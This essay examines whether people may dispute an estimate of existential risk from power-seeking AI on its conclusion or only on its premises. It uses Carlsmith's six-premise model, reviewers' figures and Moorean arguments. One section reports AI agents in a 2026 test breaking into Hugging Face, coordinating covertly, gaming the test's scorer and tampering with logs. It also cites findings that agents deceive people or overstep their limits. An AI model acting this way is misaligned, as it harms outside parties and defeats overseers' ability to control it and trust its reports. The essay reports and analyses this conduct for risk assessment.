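# Whether an estimate of existential risk can be disputed on its conclusion or only on its assumptions

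## What a model-based estimate consists of and which parts can be disputed

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Humanity has never been through one, so nobody can estimate its probability from past cases. People therefore tend to build a model. They list what would have to happen, give each item a probability, and combine these into a total. Someone who thinks the total is wrong can identify a faulty assumption, or they can reject the total and treat that as a reason to doubt the assumptions, without knowing which one is wrong. People disagree about whether the second approach is legitimate, and much of the debate concerns one estimate of the risk from artificial intelligence.

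In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gave a probability of about 5% that AI systems seeking power over humans would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He also posted the draft for comment on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021). Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied there that 5% amounts to being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen, which he considered far too confident. To him, the world seemed to be heading for the catastrophe unless something surprising prevented it. He thought an estimate that far off was a sign of a mistake in the method, and his first guess was that splitting the risk into stages had made the number too low. He named no faulty premise, and he worried that it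 might be rude to answer a careful analysis this way.

Carlsmith asked Bensinger which of the premise probabilities he would change. If the danger lay in scenarios that the premises left out, Carlsmith wanted to know which scenarios those were and how likely they were.

Bensinger found 5% absurdly low. Plenty of people find it absurdly high, and they can make the same move in the other direction.

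### Carlsmith's six premises

The 5% is a credence, a probability that expresses how strongly a person believes a claim. Carlsmith calls this credence unstable and subjective. The estimate concerns a kind of AI he labels APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware). An APS system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans, and it has a reasonably accurate picture of how gaining power would help those plans. In his argument, such a system is misaligned if problems with its objectives would lead it to seek power in ways nobody intended.

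The argument then runs as follows, with every claim about the period up to 2070.

| | Premise, supposing all the earlier ones hold | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | Building ones that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
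| 4 | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and with high impact, say more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5 | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Every figure after the first is a conditional probability, meaning the probability of one claim assuming another is true. The 65% beside premise 4 is Carlsmith's credence that AI systems will do a trillion dollars' worth of damage, assuming that people can build such systems, have strong reasons to, and find safe ones much harder to make. His credence that the first four premises are all true is the product of the first four figures, 13.5%.

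The conditions are what permit the multiplication. For any two claims, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and repeating the step for each further premise gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051.

Multiplying six unconditional credences would be a mistake because the premises clearly aren't independent. For example, if safe systems are hard to build, someone is more likely to deploy a dangerous one.

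The six figures are not equally well supported. The first comes from Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which he does not defend in the report, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. He says he has not thought very much about the sixth. His argument focuses on premises 2 to 5. For premise 5, for example, he reasons that a trillion dollars of damage (about six Hurricane Katrinas) is far short of the loss of all human control, but that a world which has already let that damage happen is in a dire state.

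Carlsmith's total has since gone up. A note he added in May 2022 puts it above 10% but gives no new figures for the premises. The report still prints the 2021 figures, which he had stopped fully endorsing, according to a reader's summary called *AI probability trees Joe Carlsmith 2022*. Readers therefore can't tell what raised the total. Changes to several premises could have done it together. For example, raising the first five figures to 75%, 90%, 50%, 70% and 45% and leaving the sixth alone gives a product of 10.1%, though no figure moves by more than ten points. Carlsmith ran a similar exercise in 2021 by putting low-end and then high-end figures into every premise, and he got totals from about 0.1% to about 40%.

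Carlsmith's argument has changed less than his numbers. *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*, which condenses it for the Oxford University Press collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), keeps the six premises, each conditional on those before it. His newest figure comes from *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, about his move to the AI company Anthropic in November 2025. He gives a "double-digit" probability, with no date or list of premises, that the technology such companies are building will destroy the entire future of the human species. This is higher than 5%, but it covers a broader outcome, and readers can't infer from it whether he changed any assumption.

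### Inputs, structure and output

The *inputs* of such an estimate are the probabilities assigned to its premises, here the six percentages. The *structure* is the choice of premises, including which routes to catastrophe they leave out, and the rule that combines them. The *output* is the resulting probability, 5.1%.

The structure is as much a choice as anything else in the model, though people tend to overlook it because it contains no numbers to dispute. In an appendix, Carlsmith tried a different structure with three premises: people can build APS systems (65%); safe ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive (35%); and deployed misaligned systems disempower humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe (20%). The product is about 4.6%, which he again rounds to 5%.

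The middle figure is 35%, compared with 40% for the corresponding premise in the longer version, because it does not assume strong incentives. Carlsmith thinks misaligned systems would look worth deploying less often without them. Together, the two versions imply that he gives the alignment premise about a 15% chance when incentives are weak, since 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.35. A critic who calls his alignment figure too low has to say which version they mean, because the same wording assumes strong incentives only in the longer one.

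The two versions are also slightly inconsistent. Any world in which all six premises hold is a world in which all three hold, so the three-premise total cannot be lower than the six-premise total. Yet the three-premise total is 4.6% and the six-premise total is 5.1%. The difference is too small to matter, since it is well within the noise that Carlsmith admits to, but it shows that a reader can find a fault in an estimate without disputing any of its inputs. At least one of the figures has to change, though the arithmetic doesn't show which.

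In practice, the inputs and the output are not fully separate either. Carlsmith had two general doubts about his own argument, neither specific to one premise. It felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are usually wrong. The people he discussed it with were also heavily selected for being worried about it. He tried, hazily by his own account, to include both doubts in the probabilities he reported, so the inputs already contain some of his opinion of the output.

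### Why the product is a lower bound

Stated without probabilities, the six premises form a deductive argument that ends in "there will be an existential catastrophe". The argument is valid, which means that if its premises are true, its conclusion must be true. It would also be sound if all its premises were in fact true, but Carlsmith doesn't claim that they are. In 2021 he put the probability that all six are true at 5%, which leaves a 95% chance that at least one is false.

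An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, though. Written out, the full risk has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(all six premises hold) + P(catastrophe, with at least one premise false).

The model computes only the first part. The second cannot be less than zero, so the product is a lower bound on the risk. Carlsmith says this too, and gives examples of how a catastrophe could happen without all the premises being true. Someone might deploy a misaligned system by accident, even though it did not look attractive to deploy, or build one out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive. Systems that fall short of the APS definition might also seek power. Premises 4 to 6 are harder to do without, since nearly any catastrophe of this type involves high-impact power-seeking that ends in disempowerment.

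How much these routes add is a matter of judgement, and Carlsmith's remarks allow a wide range. In the report he would add "a percentage point or two", for a total of 6% or 7%, though he calls the adjustment especially unprincipled. In his reply to Bensinger he says he does not see such scenarios making up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, which is his upper limit and not his estimate, the total would be a little over 10%, about the same as his revised 2022 figure. Part of that revision may reflect risk outside the premises, since he describes the new figure as covering existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI in general.

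The bound holds only if the inputs are right. If premise 3 deserves 10% instead of 40%, the product drops to 1.3%, and the real risk could be well under 5%. The bound also covers only existential risk from power-seeking AI. Carlsmith leaves out cases in which AI gives the wrong humans too much power, and cases in which misaligned systems cause a catastrophe without seeking power.

Showing that a premise is false defeats the argument and takes the product of the premises' probabilities to zero, but it doesn't show that humanity is safe, because a catastrophe could still happen by a route the premises don't cover. To conclude that the risk is low, a critic needs to address those other routes too.

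### Two things called "the conclusion"

"The conclusion" of Carlsmith's report can mean an event, that a catastrophe happens by 2070, or a probability statement, that the risk of this is about 5%. People switch between these meanings. Someone who says "AI is not going to disempower humanity, so the argument must be wrong" has rejected the event but has not yet disputed the 5% estimate, since Carlsmith in 2021 would have agreed that the catastrophe probably won't happen. Bensinger's complaint was about the probability statement.

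Time will settle whether the event occurs, but it will not settle the probability estimate in the same way. Suppose that in 2071 humans still run their own affairs. Someone who estimated the risk at 5% gave that outcome a probability of 0.95, and someone who estimated it at 40% gave it 0.60. The outcome therefore favours the lower estimate by only about 1.6 to 1, although the two estimates differ by a factor of eight. A catastrophe would favour the higher estimate by 8 to 1, but few people would then be comparing estimates.

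No observation before the deadline directly verifies "the risk is 5%", but evidence can change the number. If APS systems turn out to be feasible, the 65% for premise 1 no longer applies and the 2021 inputs yield 7.9%. If the strong incentives also appear, they yield 9.9%. In both cases people observe that a premise is true, but the figure for what follows is still a judgement.

In a later essay, Carlsmith points out that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence in something will later double, because a present credence has to equal the average of the credences one expects to hold later. So in April 2021 he should have given at most even odds to ever reaching 10%, and thirteen months later he was past it. This doesn't prove he made an error, since things with even odds happen often, but it does show that a probability estimate can be tested for coherence long before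 the event is decided.

The statement "The risk is 5%" is also ambiguous. It may report what Carlsmith believes, in which case Bensinger could hardly dispute it. Or it may be a claim about how much confidence the evidence supports, and then the two of them do disagree. Another commenter asked Bensinger what probability he thought all the evidence warranted. He put the probability of catastrophe above 95% if the first AI systems able to match top scientists in two unrelated fields are about as opaque as the systems of 2020, and if nothing has upended the world order by then. He had no unconditional figure that felt as stable. The two men were certainly far apart, but their figures were for different claims.

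### What an objector can target

An objection to one of the inputs is the easiest kind to recognise. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes premises 3 and 4. Both rely on the idea that agents with many different goals will seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad separates the claim that power would help an agent from the claim that the agent would pursue it, and both from the much stronger claim that it would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. He gives the example that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank. He concludes that the leading arguments do not establish the strong claim. If he is right, the 40% and the 65% lose much of their support, though he has not shown what should replace them.

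An objector can also accept every input and dispute how the model combines them. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates argues that averages mislead when someone's uncertainty about conditional probabilities spans several orders of magnitude, and gives a best estimate of about 1.6%. That figure is a geometric mean, and a reader commenting on the forum version replied that this is the wrong way to turn a spread of possible risks into one credence. If two worlds are equally likely, one with a risk of 0.1% and the other with a risk of 40%, the ordinary average is about 20% and the geometric mean (the square root of the product) is 2%, a tenfold difference from the same inputs. Someone who thinks the two worlds equally likely should have a credence of about 20% in catastrophe, so the reader looks right about the headline figure. The correction doesn't affect Bates's other claim, that we more probably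 than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

Bensinger objects to the model's output. Carlsmith gives one reason in a footnote why this may be less evasive than it sounds. He worded the premises loosely, so two people who dispute a premise may not mean the same thing by it, while the probability of permanent human disempowerment by 2070 seems to him less ambiguous. It may therefore be easier for people to tell that they disagree about the output than about any other part of the model.

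The last option is to reject the number altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to governments relying on any such estimate, high or low. Someone making this objection doesn't need to offer a rival estimate.

| Target | What it is in Carlsmith's model | Sample objection |
|---|---|---|
| An input | One of the six percentages | Thorstad: the usual arguments do not show that AI agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree, so premises 3 and 4 lack support. |
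| The structure | The six premises, the multiplication, and the routes left out | Bates: averaging misleads when the conditional probabilities are uncertain by orders of magnitude. |
| The output | The total of about 5% | Bensinger: 95% confidence that there will be no catastrophe is far too much. |
| The use of a number at all | The decision to state a probability and let others act on it | Narayanan and Kapoor: such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. |

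## The view that only the assumptions may be disputed

On the strictest view, a critic who rejects an estimate has to name an input they would change, a route to catastrophe that the premises leave out, or a mistake in how the model combines its figures. Until they can, they should accept the estimate, however odd it seems. By this standard, Bensinger had not yet made an objection when he called 5% far too low. Consistent with this view, Carlsmith asked Bensinger which premise he would change and which scenarios were missing.

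### Accepting the inputs and rejecting the output

Someone who accepts a model's structure and all its conditional probabilities must also accept their product. A small set of bets shows why. Suppose Ana accepts Carlsmith's first two figures, a 65% probability that people will be able to build APS systems and an 80% probability that, if they can, there will be strong incentives to do so. The product is 52%, but Ana puts the probability that both premises are true at 30%.

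If she treats her credences as fair prices and gives a claim 65%, she will pay $65 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, or sell the ticket for the same amount. A bookmaker can offer her three bets at her own prices.

| Ana's bet | Both premises true | Premise 1 true, premise 2 false | Premise 1 false |
|---|---|---|---|
| She pays $52 for a ticket worth $80 if premise 1 is true. | +$28 | +$28 | −$52 |
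| She pays $80 for a ticket worth $100 if premise 2 is true, and gets her money back if premise 1 is false. | +$20 | −$80 | $0 |
| She sells for $30 a ticket worth $100 if both are true. | −$70 | +$30 | +$30 |
| Total | −$22 | −$22 | −$22 |

Ana loses $22 whatever happens, because the first two bets together amount to buying for $52 the same ticket that she sells for $30. If she had put the probability that both premises are true above 52%, the bookmaker could have won by taking the other side of every bet. The same method works for all six premises. Someone who accepts all of Carlsmith's figures but puts the probability that all six are true at only 1% would lose about $4 on a $100 ticket.

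Ana can avoid the loss by refusing to bet, but she would still be valuing one thing at two prices. (Bets on the last premises would be hard to collect on anyway.)

The argument constrains people who find 5% too high more than people who find it too low. The product is a lower bound, so anyone who accepts the six inputs must put the total risk at 5.1% or more. That rules out a total of 1% but allows one of 50%, with the other 45 points assigned to catastrophes in which at least one premise is false. Someone who gave that total would have to think that nine-tenths of the risk comes from scenarios Carlsmith left out, and it would be fair to ask what those scenarios are.

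To be coherent, Ana must change at least one of her numbers, but the bets don't show which. She could raise her 30% to 52%, lower the first input to about 38%, or lower the second to about 46%. The further demand that she say which input is wrong needs a different argument.

### What people can do with a named input

Suppose Ana cuts the second input to 46%. She and Carlsmith now disagree about whether there will be strong incentives to build APS systems, which they can investigate. Carlsmith's main reason for doubt is that collections of specialised systems might handle most tasks without any single system that plans and understands its situation. The systems AI companies choose to build are evidence on this question. If Ana had only said that 5% felt too high, neither of them would know what to investigate.

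Carlsmith says he attached numbers to his premises partly for the sake of "facilitating productive disagreement", and he encourages other people to write sharper versions of the premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) does something close to this by setting its own claims beside Carlsmith's premises. Some of its claims are much narrower than his, such as one about whether AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can run experiments on a claim like that today.

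*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, an article from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project, turns Carlsmith's premises into an online model. Readers set a slider for each of the six probabilities and see how likely each premise is to hold along with all the earlier ones. They can also load estimates from reviewers of Carlsmith's report and compare them with their own. Because the premises are written down, readers can suggest changes to them. When research fellows discussed the model at a workshop, several wanted to split the third premise into two questions, one about how hard safe systems are to build and one about how likely people are to build unsafe ones.

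The article supports its approach with the example of a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, which had deadlocked environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies for decades. By the article's account, using a model moved the discussion to specific assumptions and options, 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on a plan, and California made it law. This is encouraging, but the account comes from people who favour the method, and engineers and biologists could inspect the platforms, whereas nobody can inspect the AI systems of 2070. The article notes that two experts on AI risk may answer the same question with 15% and 80%, which would be unusual for two meteorologists forecasting rain.

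### Where Carlsmith's reviewers disagree

Open Philanthropy asked people to review Carlsmith's report and published twelve of the reviews. One reviewer, Nate Soares, preferred a different set of premises. The other eleven gave probabilities for most or all of the report's six premises, and their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to 65%.

| | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. High-impact failures | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Stated total |
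|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

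Aschenbrenner's estimate was a tenth of Carlsmith's, although he gave the same answers on premises 2, 3 and 4. They differed only on the other three. Aschenbrenner expected APS systems to take longer, thought failures would be relatively easy for people to correct, and suspected that AI systems which escaped correction would have values only slightly off, or even better than ours.

He seems to have changed his mind about the first of these. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists a 2024 forecast of his that AI able to do every economically valuable task better than humans will arrive in 2027. If that makes premise 1 practically certain and his other five figures stand, his total rises from 0.5% to about 2%. To reach Carlsmith's 5%, he would also have to change his mind about correction or about the values of the AI systems. Readers could not have worked this out from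 his total alone.

Wallace, a philosopher of physics, and the anonymous engineer both estimated the risk at 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons, which their totals alone would not show. Wallace doubted both that anyone would build APS systems by 2070 and that safe ones would be much harder to make, but he thought serious failures almost certain if the first three premises all held. The engineer expected the systems to be built but thought people would catch the failures early.

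Thorstad's total is tiny mainly because he assigns 0.1% to premise 3 and 0.5% to premise 5. If he had used Carlsmith's 40% for both, his total would be about 0.7%, over 30,000 times higher. In his review, Thorstad asked for a better positive argument that AI agents would seek power, and he has since written a paper on that question. On the assumptions-only view, reviewers should work this way, first locating the disagreement and then investigating it.

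The online model's article gives 9.15% as the median among the eleven reviewers, but the median of their totals is only 2%. The larger number is close to the product of the median answers to the six questions. Most of the reviewers with low totals gave very low answers to just one or two questions, and those questions differed from reviewer to reviewer, so the low answers mostly don't affect the median for each question. These reviewers largely agree that the total is low but disagree about why, and it is hard to say whether that should make the low total more or less credible.

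### New evidence and the intrusion into Hugging Face

Separating an estimate into inputs also lets new evidence be used to revise a specific input. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another were using an unauthorised message board. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models.

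The incident bears most directly on Carlsmith's premise 4, that deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do more than a trillion dollars of damage. It is evidence that AI agents will break rules, coordinate and attack outsiders when this helps with their task. But according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents' main motive was to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, adds that they found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it, including by tampering with logs. They wanted a passing score, and control over Hugging Face was useful for that. Nothing in this account suggests that they were after lasting power over anyone.

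This fits a progress report from the month before the incident, in which METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. In Thorstad's terms, the intrusion supports the claim that agents will pursue useful forms of power, but gives much less support to the claim that they will pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity.

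Suppose someone starts with Carlsmith's inputs and thinks such an incident was one and a half times as likely if premise 4 is true as if it is false. They should then raise premise 4 from 65% to about 74%, which raises the total from 5.1% to 5.8%. The ratio of one and a half is only an illustration, but even if premise 4 became certain, the total would reach only 7.9% unless another input changed too. Premise 1 might change, because it requires systems that make and carry out plans, and a hack that agents coordinated over several days is good evidence of planning.

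The incident could also lower the probability of premise 4. Carlsmith gives this premise a 35% chance of being false, partly because he expects smaller accidents to come first and people to respond to them. If companies and governments respond well to this one, a trillion-dollar failure becomes less likely. Two people who read the same report could therefore move the probability in opposite directions, but they would at least know that they disagree about how companies and governments will respond.

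Someone who has only an overall estimate could also update it on the incident, by asking how much more likely the incident was in worlds that end in catastrophe than in worlds that don't. But answering that question requires judging every later step at once, and other people would find the answer very hard to check.

### Strange and unwelcome results

If only the assumptions may be disputed, people can't reject a forecast that machines will take all power from humans just because it sounds like science fiction, as many would. They have to make and defend a claim about some part of the model, for example that people would regain control after a trillion dollars of damage. The same applies to someone who dislikes an estimate of 5% because it might make governments complacent.

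In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make this demand of sceptics. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They use "destroy" loosely, to include a drastic fall in population and a world in which humans can no longer make meaningful choices. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think at least one premise is false. The paper sorts the ways a premise could be false into four "survival stories" and gives reasons to doubt each one.

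| Survival story | Premise it denies | Main difficulty, according to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. | First | AI has improved fast, and talent and money are still going into it. |
| Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research. | First | The whole world would have to agree, though each party gains by carrying on. |
| Alignment: the goals of powerful AI systems keep them from destroying humanity. | Second | Resources are scarce and humans plan to control AI, so its goals will probably conflict with ours. |
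| Oversight: people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. | Second | Safety measures are fallible, and they would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time. |

The last difficulty depends on the authors' time frame of a few thousand years. Small annual risks add up over that long. For example, a 0.1% chance of destruction each year, if the years are independent, comes to about 63% over a thousand years. Their totals are therefore not directly comparable with Carlsmith's, which stop at 2070.

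Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so the authors multiply the chances that each fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives every story a 10% chance of success gets a 66% risk of destruction. With 50% for each story the risk is 6.25%, and with 90% it is one in ten thousand. In another example, a person who has most faith in alignment gives the stories 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, in the order of the table, and gets a risk of 21.6%. The authors don't endorse one total, but they think the 90% figures are far too optimistic and that the risk is significant, say at least 5%.

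They conclude that sceptics bear a burden of proof and should explain how humanity will survive. A sceptic can easily point out that stories of destruction are speculative, but the sceptic relies on a story too, usually without spelling it out, and it may be just as speculative.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that finding flaws in stories of doom is enough to make the risk low. In this model, someone who gives the four survival stories equal chances and wants a risk below 1% has to give each of them at least 68%. But a sceptic doesn't need to rely on one story in particular. Someone who gives each story 50% thinks humanity has a 94% chance of surviving, without thinking any of the stories more likely than not. A sceptic has to give a set of probabilities and can spread the doubt over several premises.

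### People who reject the structure

None of this applies to a person who does not accept the model's structure. Carlsmith and *AI Survival Stories* both multiply a few conditional probabilities, but omissions have opposite effects in the two models. Carlsmith lists steps to catastrophe, so his product is too low if he missed a route. *AI Survival Stories* lists ways to be saved, and missing one makes its product too high. The paper discusses several odd cases, such as hostile AI systems that keep one another in check, and mostly treats them as versions of its four stories. It also acknowledges that one could add a fifth category for everything else. A critic of either total could accept every input and still reasonably object that the list is incomplete.

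The forecaster Kokotajlo gave six figures that multiply to about 44%, but his total was 65%. The two are consistent because the product is only a lower bound, but about a third of his total doesn't come from any of the six inputs. He worried that splitting a risk into many stages pushes the answer down. If he is right, asking him which input he would change does not address his objection.

A step can also be unclear in a way that affects every later step. At the workshop on the online model, the fellows noticed that premise 3 could be true in a world that also has safe and powerful AI systems, which might help defend people against the dangerous ones. To estimate the probabilities of premises 4 and 5 properly, a reader has to imagine worlds with and without those safe systems and average over both. Two readers who imagine different mixtures of these worlds can both enter 65% and mean different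 things by it.

### Different inputs with the same total

Even among people who accept a structure, the total tells you little about the inputs. Growiec and Prettner, who are economists, show this with a model of their own. Transformative AI arrives with probability *p*₁. If it does, it takes over the important decisions with probability *p*₂. Its goals are then wrong from the start with probability *p*₃. If they are right at the start, they can still go wrong later, and *p*₄ is the probability that the AI cannot correct them. The probability of doom, meaning human extinction or permanent disempowerment, is

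*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

The authors know of nobody who has asked experts for these four probabilities, so they choose inputs that roughly reproduce totals well-known people have stated in public. They call these inputs illustrations and warn readers not to attribute them to those people.

Setting all four inputs to 50% gives 19%, close to the 20% that Growiec and Prettner list for the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Setting them to 100%, 30%, 30% and 50% gives 20%, which is within the range of 10% to 25% that they list for Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The totals are practically the same, but new evidence can affect them differently. If it became certain that transformative AI was coming, the first total would double to about 38%. The second wouldn't change, because it already treats transformative AI as certain. Growiec and Prettner add that the two cases also have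 different implications for economic growth and human welfare.

So a critic who is sure that 20% is wrong can't work back from it to the faulty input, yet the rule requires them to name one. Defenders of the rule might answer that the critic should ask for the inputs first, which is reasonable if the person who gave the estimate has any. But Growiec and Prettner's exercise also shows how easily someone could start with a total they like and choose plausible-looking inputs to match. Critics could then dispute each input, even though the inputs had nothing to do with why the person believed the total.

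## The view that an implausible conclusion counts against the assumptions

A critic who is sure that a total is wrong but can't find the faulty input has a respectable precedent in G. E. Moore, a Cambridge philosopher of the early twentieth century. Moore often argued with people who held that time is unreal, or that nobody knows whether anything exists outside their own mind. He was more certain that he had eaten breakfast before lunch than of any premise in an argument that time is unreal, so he concluded that at least one premise was false, even if he couldn't say which. This is called a Moorean reply, and Bensinger made something like it when he rejected Carlsmith's estimate of 5%.

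### Moore's reply to the sceptic

Moore once held up one hand, then the other, and said he had proved that external objects exist. William Lycan, in *Moore Against the New Skeptics*, thinks many philosophers misread Moore when they objected that he had assumed what he needed to prove.

Suppose someone has a valid argument that time is unreal. If time is unreal, nothing happens before anything else, so Moore did not have breakfast before lunch. Because the argument is valid, its premises can't all be true if Moore did have breakfast first. A person can accept the conclusion or give up a premise, and logic doesn't settle which. Lycan therefore calls a deductive proof "an invitation to compare plausibility".

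Lycan can't see how anyone could be surer of a premise like the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart's, that being past or future is a property an event has by itself, than Moore is of his memory of his breakfast. Moore can therefore reject the argument without knowing which premise is false, or even what the premises are. Lycan agrees that finding the false one would be instructive. He likes Gilbert Harman's proposal that philosophers collect sceptical arguments, decide which premise to drop from each, and build a theory of knowledge out of the results. But he doesn't think Moore has to find the false premise before he can keep his belief, as the assumptions-only view would require.

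Thomas Kelly argues in *Faits mooréens et révision des croyances, ou le sceptique peut-il gagner ?*, the French version of his 2005 paper *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision*, that a person can reasonably reject an argument without finding a fault in it. When someone examines an argument and finds no flaw, either the argument has none or it has one that this person lacks the knowledge or skill to see. If the conclusion is absurd enough, a hidden flaw is the better explanation. Kelly describes this as an unusually modest form of dogmatism, because it relies on people taking their own limitations seriously. He quotes David Armstrong on Zeno's ancient arguments that nothing moves. Armstrong allowed that philosophers may still not fully understand these arguments after 2,500 years, but he was certain that they should not persuade anyone to stop believing in motion.

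Some invented numbers show how Kelly's reasoning works. Suppose a reader gives an argument a 1% chance of being sound before examining it, and would overlook the flaw in 30% of flawed arguments. If the reader examines the argument and finds no flaw, the chance that it is sound rises to only about 3%. If the reader had started at 50%, it would have risen to about 77%. A sound argument has a true conclusion, so the starting figure can't be higher than the reader's credence in the conclusion. An implausible conclusion therefore keeps the starting figure low.

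Other philosophers doubt that common sense is always more credible than the premises of an argument against it. Susanna Rinard's *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* starts from a point that Lycan accepts, that science can overturn common sense. She argues that scientific arguments rely on philosophical assumptions. When such an argument succeeds, those assumptions must be more credible than the common-sense belief it defeats, and a purely philosophical argument could have premises that are just as credible. Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, argues that Kelly's critique of scepticism fails. Even if these objections succeed, a valid argument still leaves open which claim to give up.

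### How doubt divides among the premises

Most premises in a risk estimate are neither certain nor absurd, so the Moorean reply needs a version with probabilities. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, asks what someone who is fairly sure of the premises of a valid argument should think about its conclusion. Define the doubt about a claim, *u*, as one minus its probability. The doubt about the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the doubts about the premises:

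*u*(C) ≤ *u*(A₁) + *u*(A₂) + … + *u*(Aₙ).

Edgington credits the philosopher Ernest Adams with seeing why this result matters, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) traces it to Patrick Suppes in 1966. Edgington illustrates it with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 long, whose lengths represent the probabilities of two premises. Laid lengthwise in the box, the matches must overlap for at least 0.7 of its length. The overlap represents the cases in which both premises are true, and the conclusion is true in all of those cases.

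If a valid argument has three premises, each with a probability of 0.9, then each premise has a 0.1 chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is at most 0.3, so the conclusion must have a probability of at least 0.7.

Now suppose a critic has other grounds for giving that conclusion a probability of 0.2. The critic's doubt about it is 0.8, so the critic's doubts about the three premises must add up to at least 0.8. Split evenly, that is about 0.27 each, which leaves each premise with a probability of about 0.73. If asked which premise is wrong, the critic could truthfully and consistently answer that at least one probably is, even though each premise, taken alone, is probably true.

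The figure of 0.27 is the minimum doubt required, and it is enough only if the premises never fail together and the conclusion is false whenever one of them fails. If the premises are independent, the probability of each has to fall to about 0.58, since 0.58 cubed is about 0.2. The probabilities have to fall further if the conclusion could be true even when a premise is false. If half of the critic's 0.2 comes from such cases, the probability of each independent premise would have to fall to about 0.46, which means the critic would have to think each one more likely false than true.

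The more premises an argument has, the less the critic has to doubt each one. The critic needs a doubt of 0.8 if there is only one premise, but a doubt of 0.08 about each can be enough if there are ten. In the extreme case of a lottery with a million tickets, someone can be almost certain that any given ticket will lose and still know that one will win.

Adding unnecessary premises to an argument doesn't help the critic, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a refinement by Adams in which doubts about a premise count only as far as the conclusion depends on it. In its example, the first premise is essential, either the second or the third is needed but not both, and the fourth is unnecessary. The doubts about them are 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11, which add up to 9/11. But doubts about the second and third premises count at half weight and doubt about the fourth doesn't count,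 so the doubt about the conclusion can be at most 3/11. Similarly, a critic of an AI risk argument gains little from doubting one reason why companies would build dangerous systems if another reason would support the conclusion equally well.

Carlsmith's model multiplies six factors. Their geometric mean, the single value that could replace each factor without changing the product, is about 0.61 for a product of 5% and about 0.46 for a product of 1%. A critic can therefore cut Carlsmith's total to a fifth, from 5% to 1%, by cutting every input by just under a quarter.

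| Premise | Carlsmith in 2021 | Every input cut by the same proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 50% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 61% |
| 3. Alignment hard | 40% | 31% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 50% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 31% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 73% |
| Product | 5% | 1% |

The critic has not refuted any of the premises, and most of the new figures would not look strange in a review of Carlsmith's report. A critic who thinks the product should be five times higher has a slightly harder task, because the average factor has to rise from 0.61 to 0.79. That critic can also keep the inputs unchanged and attribute the extra risk to routes to catastrophe that the premises don't cover.

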